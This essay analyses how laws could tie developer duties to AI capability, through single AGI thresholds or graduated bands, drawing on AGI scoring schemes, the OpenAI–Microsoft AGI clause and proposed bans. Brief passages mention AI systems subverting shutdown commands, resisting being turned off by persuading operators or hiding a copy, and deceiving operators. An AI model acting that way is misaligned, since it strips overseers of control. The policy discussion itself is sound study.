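# Score bands or a single AGI line: two ways to attach legal duties to AI capability

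## Composite capability scores and the two ways to attach duties to them

Some laws, contracts and company policies make a developer's obligations depend on how capable its AI system is. The developer of a weak system has few obligations or none, while the developer of a stronger one may have to report to a regulator, run safety tests, get approval before release, or keep the system off the market. Here, "duty" means anything a developer must do or refrain from doing.

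A law can attach duties to a capability score in two ways. It can set a single threshold at artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely the point where an AI system matches people across the whole range of mental work, and impose no duties on developers whose systems fall below it. Or it can divide the scale into bands and add duties band by band, so that the developer of a system halfway to AGI already has some.

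Both designs need something to measure, and the simplest candidate is a composite score, one number that combines results on several abilities or indicators. Most existing AI schemes instead grade by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), by the developer's revenue, or by separate hazards such as help with biological weapons. But the two designs are easiest to compare on a composite score, and one that runs from zero to AGI has existed since 2025.

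### How the AGI score adds up

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They borrow their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from about a century of test results. Three of the ten abilities concern memory: working memory, the storage of new long-term memories and the retrieval of old ones. The other seven are speed, vision, hearing, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing. Each of the ten is worth at most 10 percentage points, and the AGI score is the plain sum:

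AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, where each s lies between 0 and 10.

The points for each ability split further. Speed has ten small tasks worth one point each. Memory storage has four points for linking new pieces of information, three for retaining the gist of material such as stories and films, and three for verbatim recall.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, totals 27% on this scale and GPT-5, from 2025, totals 57%. In mathematics the score went from 4 to the full 10, and in on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7. On memory storage both models have 0, because neither can durably learn anything new once its training is over. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute most of the gain to image and audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window, which is the amount of material a model can take in at once. (Khoja is a co-author of the score.)

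It is unclear whether anyone has graded a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses ability scores from their original table. The published totals are therefore old, and 57% is not a reliable measure of the current state of the art.

### What one total leaves out

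Consider two made-up systems.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, memory retrieval | 10 each | 6 each |
| Memory storage, vision, hearing, speed | 0 each | 6 each |
| AGI score | 60% | 60% |

System A has full marks in the abilities that someone planning a cyberattack would plausibly want most, while System B is middling at everything. Both total 60%, so any rule based only on the total, such as a score band, puts them under the same duties.

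Even apart from uneven profiles, a composite score can miss dangerous expertise, because each ability stops earning points at the level of a well-educated adult. A system with an educated person's knowledge of biology and one with a specialist virologist's can both earn full marks for science. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that how dangerous an AI is need not match how general it is. They define "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They say both may arrive before or after AGI, so neither has a fixed place on the 0 to 100% scale.

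Could a better formula repair this? Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for a total absence of another. He replaces it with the generalised mean. With the ten abilities rescaled to run from 0 to 100, this is

AGI(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls to 0 (the geometric mean) and then to −1 (the harmonic mean), low scores pull the result down more. Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1, replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. On his measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (the figure in an earlier version of the score) to 24%.

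This seems to measure generality better, but it could work worse as a trigger for duties. System B, the all-rounder, would stay at 60% because all its abilities are equal, while System A, the specialist, would fall to about 16%. System A may well be the more dangerous of the two, yet it would score far below a threshold set to cover System B.

A single number is easier to defend if abilities tend to rise together, because profiles as lopsided as System A's should then be rare. This defense is weaker than it was a few years ago. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that, on one set of four benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024. The share fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Four benchmarks are limited evidence, but the drop weakens the case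 for composite scores. The same paper separates three uses of a score, which are describing test results, predicting something beyond the tests, and guiding a decision. Evidence that supports one use does not carry over to the next, so a score used as a legal trigger needs evidence that it is suitable for guiding decisions.

Measurement error also matters more once legal duties depend on the score. The AGI score is a set of task descriptions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems by hand and reach different totals. Their own figure for GPT-5 was 58% in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* in October 2025, and it is 57% in the current paper. A one-point difference matters little for tracking progress, but it determines whether duties apply to a system right beside the line. A statute would therefore have to name an official grader and fix the weights,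 and the psychological theory offers little help with either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the theory predates the dispute about AGI, whereas the adaptation of the tests to machines, the weighting and the certification are later choices specific to AI.

Other measures have the same problem near a threshold. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score from the research organisation Epoch AI, does cover 2026 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). A line at 162 would put the two models on opposite sides even though their ranges mostly overlap.

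A score also depends on what the grader tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a single benchmark, but a composite score would have the same ambiguity, so a law would have to specify which set-up counts.

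### A scale that already has bands

Two years before the AGI score, researchers at Google DeepMind had cut the path to AGI into named steps. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank systems by how they compare with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | ordinary software, or people doing the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
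| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group has the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A second dimension separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is Superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of September 2023 were general but only Emerging, because they reached the Competent level on just a few tasks, such as writing short essays.

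A general system's level depends on its performance across most tasks, so a level can hide a dangerous peak in one ability, just as a total score can. Morris and colleagues note that a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. They also match levels with risks, not all of which increase with level. An Expert system threatens more jobs than a Competent one but probably makes fewer plain mistakes, and many of the most extreme concerns, such as an AI deceiving its operators, apply to the top two levels. If they are right, a sensible set of bands would change the kind of duty from band to band and might even drop some duties at higher levels.

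Regulators could not apply the levels as they stand, because the paper offers no benchmark and its authors hesitate to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They guess only that the share is very high but below 100%.

Neither group proposes its scale as a legal trigger. Morris and colleagues hope that shared definitions will help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues offer their total as a measure of the distance to AGI, but they warn that it "could be misleading" and advise people to report the ability profile alongside it. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues moves further from a single number. It compares a system with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, separately on each of ten faculties,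 and illustrates the method only with hypothetical systems. It mentions governance as a purpose but sets no duties.

### The two designs as tables

Suppose a legislature adopted the AGI score anyway. With a single bright line, meaning a scheme that has only one line, the core of the statute fits into two rows:

| AGI score | Duties |
|---|---|
| below 100% | none |
| 100% | reporting, safety tests, no deployment without approval |

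With bands it might look like this (the lines and the duties are made up):

| AGI score | Duties |
|---|---|
| below 25% | none |
| 25% to just under 50% | reporting |
| 50% to just under 75% | reporting and safety tests |
| 75% to just under 100% | reporting, more safety tests, limits on deployment |
| 100% | all of these, and no deployment without approval |

A *line* is a score at which duties change. A *band* is the range between two lines, within which duties stay the same. The *jump* is the rise in the cost of duties when a system crosses a line. A *cliff effect* is a large change in duties caused by a very small change in the score. *Holding back* means keeping a score just under a line to avoid the jump.

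Under the first table, OpenAI would have no duties for GPT-4 or GPT-5. Under the second, it would have to report on GPT-4 and also run safety tests on GPT-5. The designs differ most over systems of *intermediate level*, those above ordinary systems and below the scheme's highest line. A single line at 100% could leave such systems without duties for some time. In the article with Hiscott, Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott also expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. If they are right, a system could reach 90% and remain free of duties until that breakthrough happened.

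A weakness of bands is that they give developers a reason to limit a model's capability at every threshold, and because the score is a sum of ten abilities, developers can choose which ones to leave out. GPT-5 has 6 points for hearing and speech and 4 for vision. Without them it would total at most 47% and drop into the reporting band, while keeping its full marks in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the opposite manipulation, in which companies inflate scores by training on material close to the tests. Their remedy, rephrasing the questions, would not expose a developer who wanted a low score.

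### Duties that can grow with the score

How gradually duties can increase from one score band to the next depends on the type of duty. Reporting is the easiest to extend, because a regulator can ask for more detail or more frequent reports at little cost. Reporting duties are also a natural way to reveal differences that a single total score hides. Even the lowest band can require the full ability profile, which would show that System A and System B have different abilities.

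Testing is a *divisible duty*, meaning that a regulator can raise it in small amounts, like a fee. Ten more hours of testing add somewhat to the cost, so the duty can grow with the score. Testing can also cover what the score misses. Burnell and colleagues stress that tests of mental ability do not replace tests of a system in the setting where people will use it, so a regulator could use the composite score only to decide who must test, and require tests for specific hazards. A specialized system that is dangerous but scores below the lowest threshold would still be exempt.

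Limits on deployment are harder to grade, because a licence or a ban is either in force or not. Morris and colleagues do supply some intermediate steps in a second scale, which describes how much a system does without a person. On this scale, a system can serve as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, or a fully autonomous agent. They point out that developers need not grant a system all the autonomy it could handle. A regulator could apply this by letting systems in one band answer questions but not act on their own. Each permission is still all or nothing, so a scheme that limits deployment will have some jumps however many bands it has.

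## A single AGI line: the OpenAI–Microsoft contract and calls for a prohibition

The best-documented example of a single AGI line was in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The contract dealt with commercial rights, whereas a safety law would impose duties, but the structure is the same, with major changes taking effect at AGI and none before it.

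### How the contract worked

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three rounds, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In return it got several streams of income and a licence to build products on OpenAI's technology. The licence covered only pre-AGI technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Yet the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in anything after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's trial report, *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

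OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at most work of economic value. It gives no test for this, so a lot depended on who would decide. In November 2023, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quoted OpenAI as saying that the board of its nonprofit parent would decide, and that a system found to be AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Three of the six board members were OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, though he saw no legal obstacle. He thought the structure could lead to a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interests as an investor could conflict with those of the controlling nonprofit.

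That same month the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, hundreds said they would go, and the board reinstated Altman five days after firing him. Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board, testified that he had feared the firing would destroy the company. Although the dispute was not about AGI, it is hard to imagine the same board cutting Microsoft off and not reversing the decision.

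In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a second definition of AGI in the 2023 agreement, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under this definition, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to earn the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Someone would have to forecast whether a system met this condition, because, as Willison quotes it, it concerned the *ability* to generate the money. A test of profits already earned would have been easier to apply than the charter's definition, since accountants could count them. The condition also made an early finding of AGI unlikely. The Decoder, in *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. A regulator could hardly use such a condition, because a dangerous system may lose money, and a system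 kept for internal use has no sales.

The Information's source also claimed that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the account from the trial, in which, until 2025, Microsoft had no rights once AGI was reached. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so outsiders could not resolve the discrepancy.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

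Fortune (2025) described the power to declare AGI as possible leverage for OpenAI over Microsoft, which was reportedly worried that OpenAI would use it prematurely. OpenAI lost the final say in October 2025, when the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that how the panel would work and which definition it would use were unclear. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, published on Microsoft's blog and elsewhere, that the terms had not changed.

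The October terms also reduced what a finding of AGI would do. Six months later the companies removed the finding altogether:

| Microsoft's position | October 2025 terms, before AGI | October 2025 terms, once the panel verifies AGI | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | exclusive | continues to 2032 without exclusivity | non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Access for outside developers to OpenAI's models | only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with a few exceptions | Azure loses its exclusivity | any cloud, but products launch first on Azure |
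| OpenAI's confidential research methods | access until 2030 at the latest | access ends | OpenAI winds down the transfer of frontier research |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | about 20% | ends | same percentage to 2030, up to a cap |

Even after a finding, Microsoft would have kept the models, including their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). But OpenAI was to share 20% of its revenue with Microsoft until the panel made its finding, so a finding one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion it earned that year.

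OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on April 27, which appear to be the latest published as of October 2026. Payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report, confirms that the companies scrapped the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has to announce that it has reached AGI.

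"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times. Both companies had good lawyers and strong reasons to want a line they could apply, and they ended up with two dates and a cap, which anyone can check. This suggests that large consequences should not depend on a single AGI finding, but it is not conclusive, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, including under a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, and to prepare for a stock market listing.

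### Prohibitions at superintelligence

Campaigners and legislators have mostly drawn their line above AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

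The AGI score cannot be used to locate this line, because its maximum represents the level of a well-educated adult. A system that scores 100% might be far short of superintelligence or well past it. The closest match is the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, a general system that is better than every human. A developer could therefore build AGI without breaching the prohibition. The Statement also leaves open who would measure the consensus and the buy-in, which is reasonable in a petition, but a legislature would have to decide this.

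The signatories' proposed ban on *development* also has a timing problem, because developers learn much of what a system can do only after training it. If the ban applied only to systems proven to be superintelligent, it would take effect after the development it was meant to prevent. To work, it would have to apply earlier, based on a forecast or some sign that a system was getting close.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, does apply earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on September 3, 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, and would also pause "advanced AI development" until Congress sets federal safety rules. Common Dreams reports three descriptions of what developers could not build:

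- programs capable of surpassing human cognition and performance
- programs capable of undermining and overthrowing human governments
- programs that can subvert shutdown commands

The first is a line on general capability, while the other two concern particular hazards. A system could probably learn to get around a shutdown command long before it surpassed people at everything else, so the prohibition might apply to a system with only intermediate general capability.

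The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also regulate systems well below superintelligence, because the agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks.

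An earlier bill, from March 2026, would avoid the problem of measuring capability by prohibiting the construction of new AI data centres. An inspector can see a data centre being built, unlike a capability, but the bill would also stop projects that have nothing to do with superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence and the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That letter set a single line at a low level, since GPT-4 has an AGI score of only 27%.

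### Is one line easier to apply?

The most obvious argument for a single line is simplicity. A legislature can write it in one sentence, most developers can quickly tell that it doesn't affect them, and the regulator can spend its whole budget on the few systems that might be close to it. Bands need several thresholds, each of which has its own list of duties and could prompt a lawsuit.

I think this is right about stating the rule and about systems far below the line. A chatbot that books restaurant tables, for example, is not AGI by anyone's definition. But it is much less convincing about systems near the line.

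In September 2026, people disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. It scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model. These results did not settle the question, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, did not claim that the model was AGI. If the October 2025 contract had still been in force and OpenAI had declared AGI, the panel would have had to decide how much weight to give each result, and a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on its decision.

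ARC-AGI-3 is a single benchmark, not a composite score, but suppose a law treated the two results as AGI scores. Under the made-up bands from the previous section, both would trigger reporting and safety tests, and the higher one would add more tests and limits on deployment. With a single line at 95%, the developer would have no duties under the lower result and all of them under the higher one. With a single line at 100%, it would have none under either. Bands wouldn't remove the ambiguity, but a wrong answer would have smaller consequences.

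A single ruling also gives everyone affected a reason to fight over it. Under the contract, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Under a prohibition, the developer would instead want the answer to be "not yet", as would its investors and the customers who rely on the system, while its competitors might want the opposite. Officials would know that a "yes" could take a product worth billions off the market, and some would probably wait for more evidence. Bands lower the stakes of each ruling but require more rulings, so a regulator with few staff might reasonably prefer one large dispute.

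### Systems below the line

A single high line imposes no duties on systems below it. This is its main attraction for people who think that ordinary AI does far more good than harm. The introductory note to the Statement on Superintelligence begins with the claim that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and a prohibition confined to superintelligence would let companies keep building them, with no compliance costs for small developers.

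The drawback of a single line is that the regulator has no right to information about a system until it reaches the line. A system stuck at 90% because it lacks memory storage could stay unreported and untested, and a specialised system that could design a pathogen might never reach the line.

It also means that nobody would have practised before the first application for approval, which would concern the most capable system anyone had built. The developer would never have run the required tests for a regulator, and the officials would never have read such a report or rejected an application. They would have to find the flaws in their procedures on the case where a mistake matters most. The AGI panel had a similar weakness. It was part of the contract for six months, and the companies dropped it without any public ruling to show how it would decide.

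Companies and officials can rehearse voluntarily, which would help with the companies that choose to take part. But a regulator with no powers below the line cannot make the others take part, and those may be the companies it most needs to practice with.

### Coordination and small steps

A better argument for a single line comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plan and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. People can coordinate on an option that stands out, even if nothing else recommends it. Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Two armies can settle on using no poison gas without discussing it, whereas allowing some gas would require them to agree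 on how much, where and in what circumstances.

By the same reasoning, rival companies or governments might find it easier to agree on "no superintelligence" than on five bands, because any particular set of bands looks arbitrary. The range of people who signed a call for a ban offers some support for this. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as signatories, and they would be unlikely to agree on how much testing each band should require.

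However, soldiers can tell whether the other side has used gas, but AI capability rises by degrees. OpenAI itself wrote in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". A single line may therefore help rivals agree on a ban without helping them notice that someone has broken it. An agreement needs both, because each rival will hold back only if it believes the other is doing the same.

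The law professor Eugene Volokh supplies a different argument in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). People often let a small change pass because opposing it hardly seems worth the effort. A series of such changes can lead to a result they would have rejected as a single proposal. Bands look vulnerable to this. An industry could ask a regulator to move one threshold from 50% to 53%, and later to drop one test from the list. Few voters would notice either change, whereas repealing a prohibition on superintelligence would make the news.

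The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft suggests that a single line can also be weakened in steps. The line stayed at AGI until the end, but the consequences of crossing it shrank. Microsoft began with no rights after AGI, then gained a licence to later models in October 2025, and the companies removed the trigger in April 2026. This was easier than changing a statute because two companies could agree on it in private. But legislators could weaken a prohibition in the same way, by keeping the line at AGI while adding exemptions or softening the penalties.

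Gradual progress also makes the decision harder for whoever has to determine that a model is AGI. If each new model scores two points more than the last, no single release stands out as the first AGI, and an official who accepted the previous model will find it awkward to prohibit one that is barely different. Bands have this problem at every threshold, though an official would probably find it easier to demand another report than to impose a ban.

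### Adding notice duties below the line

Supporters of a single line can answer several of these objections by requiring notice. For example, the prohibition could stay at 100%, but a developer would have to inform the regulator when a system reaches 80%. Officials would then get some warning and practice, and almost everyone below 80% would still be left alone.

This is a sensible repair, but it makes the scheme graduated. A developer has no duties while its systems score below 80%, has to give notice between 80% and 100%, and faces the prohibition at 100%. The law may also need a third line at some lower score. Developers have to measure their systems before 80% to know when they reach it, and a regulator who doesn't trust them to do this will want to require it.

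Adding a notice requirement at 80% means choosing how many lines to have and how much to add at each, which is the same choice that a designer of bands faces. A defender of the single line could reply that a notice takes so little work that it hardly counts as a duty. Such a notice does create only a small jump in duties, and so only a small incentive to hold back at 80%. It also leaves in place the large jump at 100% and most of the clarity that made a single line attractive.

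Existing schemes have moved in this direction. The October 2025 contract limited the training compute of models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI, and the limits applied before anyone had declared AGI. Under the Sanders bill, the new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, has proposed tiers of duties that start with requirements much less strict than a prohibition.

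## Tiered proposals that end in a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute proposed a tiered scheme eight months before it published the Statement on Superintelligence. The top tier is an explicit ban. The tier below, which covers systems well short of superintelligence, requires a mathematical proof of safety that no developer can yet give for a large AI model, so it is also a ban in practice.

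### Five tiers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) splits AGI into three properties that share its initials.

- *Strong autonomy* means that a system can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars have it and GPT-4 doesn't.
- *Strong generality* means a wide scope, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it and AlphaFold doesn't.
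- *Strong intelligence* means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold has it, as does OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but GPT-4 doesn't.

A system's tier is the number of these properties it has. This count is a coarse composite score, with only four possible values. Training compute and running speed define a fifth tier.

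| Tier | System | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the three properties | none | none |
| 1 | one property | none | safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | two properties | registration with the national authority | official approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level |
| 3 | all three properties (AGI) | official approval of a safety and security plan in advance | official certification of a formal proof that the system is secure, controllable and robust to malicious use, and has a kill switch nobody can remove |
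| 4 | over 10^27 FLOP in training, or over 10^20 FLOP per second when running | prohibited | prohibited |

The deployment duties apply in every country where people can use the system. The prohibition in tier 4 lasts until governments agree to lift the compute cap. The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold in tier 1 because it is better than any human at its task but neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in tier 1, because it could attempt almost anything but was often wrong. The Institute puts o3 in tier 2 as a general system with human-level reasoning.

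A month later, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) included a similar table with a few changes. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Institute, but he published the essay in his own name.

### Where an agent of 2026 would fall

The Institute's examples stop at o3. A later example would be an agent built on a 2026 model such as GPT-6 Astra. A company gives it a software project and leaves it for hours to plan, write and test the code. The classification that follows is an outside reading of the definitions, and the Institute has not endorsed it.

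The agent is general if GPT-4 was, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can also learn unfamiliar tasks. Since o3 already counted as strongly intelligent, it would be hard to argue that a more capable successor does not. The agent also works for hours without anyone approving its steps, which fits the definition of strong autonomy. These three properties put it in tier 3.

If the company sells the same model as a chatbot that only answers questions, the chatbot lacks autonomy under the Institute's definition and drops to tier 2. Aguirre's broader definition includes any system that "can easily be made to" act on its own. A developer can often turn a chatbot into an agent by adding ordinary software around it, so the chatbot probably stays in tier 3 under his definition.

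A system can enter tier 3, which is labelled AGI, with an AGI score far below 100%. GPT-4, which scores 27%, already has one of the three properties, and a system with no long-term memory could plausibly have all three. The developer of the 2026 agent would therefore need a formal proof under the Institute's tiers, but would have no duties under a single line set at an AGI score of 100%.

### Three yes-or-no lines

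The ladder is less gradual than it looks, because a regulator has to answer yes or no for each property, and a small change can flip the answer. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous and narrow. If it drives slightly worse than an expert, it has only one of the properties, autonomy, and is in tier 1. If a software update brings it up to expert level, it gains strong intelligence and moves to tier 2. Its maker must then register the training and get a numerical risk assessment approved in each country, even though the update probably made the car safer.

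Like the AGI score, the count ignores what the system is good at. The Institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being told the rules, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts it in tier 2 with o3. An expert virology system that only answers questions would be in tier 1 with AlphaFold, though Aguirre says in a note that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. A regulator could add separate triggers for dangerous specialties, but then the tier would no longer be a simple count.

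Autonomy is the easiest property for a developer to adjust. Suppose the company behind the 2026 agent adds a button that a person must click before each action, and claims this is significant human oversight. The company would give up little by doing this, especially if customers click without reading. The tactic would fail under Aguirre's broader wording, because the company could easily remove the button again.

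The scheme is meant to encourage some kinds of holding back. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to build "Tool AI", which people can control to a degree that matches its risk, and Aguirre suggests training models with a limited ability to plan. A company that did this to stay in tier 2 would have made a safer product. The regulator would have to tell a real limit from a removable one. It may also find few real limits, because, as Aguirre concedes, pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others. He thinks it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, frontier systems would not stay in tier 2 for long.

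### Could any developer satisfy tier 3?

Tier 1 requires an audit, which tier 0 does not. The audit includes attempts to make the system misbehave, with and without access to its internals. Like other testing, auditing is a divisible duty.

Tier 2 requires the developer to quantify the risk of major harm. The Future of Life Institute compares this with the rule for American nuclear plants, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. Nuclear engineers can calculate this risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. No equivalent method is accepted for chatbots, which have no list of parts that fail independently. The strictness of tier 2 therefore depends on how much risk officials permit and what evidence they accept. A regulator who insisted on nuclear standards could keep o3 off the market.

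Tier 3 requires formal verification, which proves that a property holds in every case, not just the cases someone tested. The developer states the property in a logical language, describes the program exactly, and produces a proof that a computer can check. Aguirre writes that this is possible now for "quite short programs and simple properties". A frontier model consists of hundreds of billions of learned numbers or more, and the required properties are far from simple. For example, the Institute wants a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Even with better proof software, someone would first have to define "resist" so that it covers persuading the operator, hiding a copy and anything else the system might try.

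So the 2026 agent could not meet the requirement, and it seems that no other current system with all three properties could either. The Future of Life Institute hopes that AI systems will soon write verifiable code that does what a neural network has learned to do, and that companies will deploy the code in place of the network. This may happen, but until it does, tier 3 effectively bans deployment.

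This appears to be intentional, since Aguirre describes his measures as a way to maintain a "prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence". He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. He hopes this would lead companies not to build full AGI until they can control it. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would not face this stricter liability, so this duty also changes abruptly when a system gains its third property.

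Aguirre's own version of tier 3 is less strict as written. It requires a safety case (a written argument supported by evidence) showing that the risk is bounded and that the system meets a list of specifications, including alignment with human values. Tier 2 in his table also requires a safety case, so the jump between the tiers is smaller. An official who shares his views would probably reject every tier 3 application today, but a more lenient one could approve some without a formal proof.

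The ban on deployment also depends on the scheme's vaguest line. Aguirre argues that definitions of prohibited development should be "as crisp as possible", and the compute cap meets this standard. But he admits that no existing definition would get everyone to agree on whether AGI exists, and tier 3 depends on that kind of judgment. A developer whose agent is near the autonomy line would face much the same dispute as under a single AGI line, and could be barred from deploying its product. For that developer, the tiers still produce a cliff effect, but at a lower level of capability.

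A company may still train a tier 3 system once the authority approves its plan, even if it has no prospect of deploying the system. Aguirre himself warns against this, writing that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it. The authority could avoid this by rejecting the plan, which would make tier 3 a ban on training as well as deployment.

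### Light duties for low-risk tools

The best argument for the ladder is that it leaves most useful AI alone, or nearly so. The Future of Life Institute compares it to the five-tier American classification of drugs and says nobody would want nuclear reactors tested in the same category as sandwiches. It expects companies to compete to meet the standards. Aguirre adds that society would give up little by avoiding AGI, because narrow tools can provide most of the benefits with a small fraction of the compute. He notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. The ladder would also give officials practice they would lack under a single high line.

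However, the duties at the bottom are heavier than the argument suggests. The developer of AlphaFold, the Institute's own example of beneficial AI, would need a safety audit in every country where scientists can use the system. So would a start-up with a general but unreliable chatbot. Aguirre's table fits the argument better, because it requires a safety case in tier 1 only where the risk and the use warrant one.

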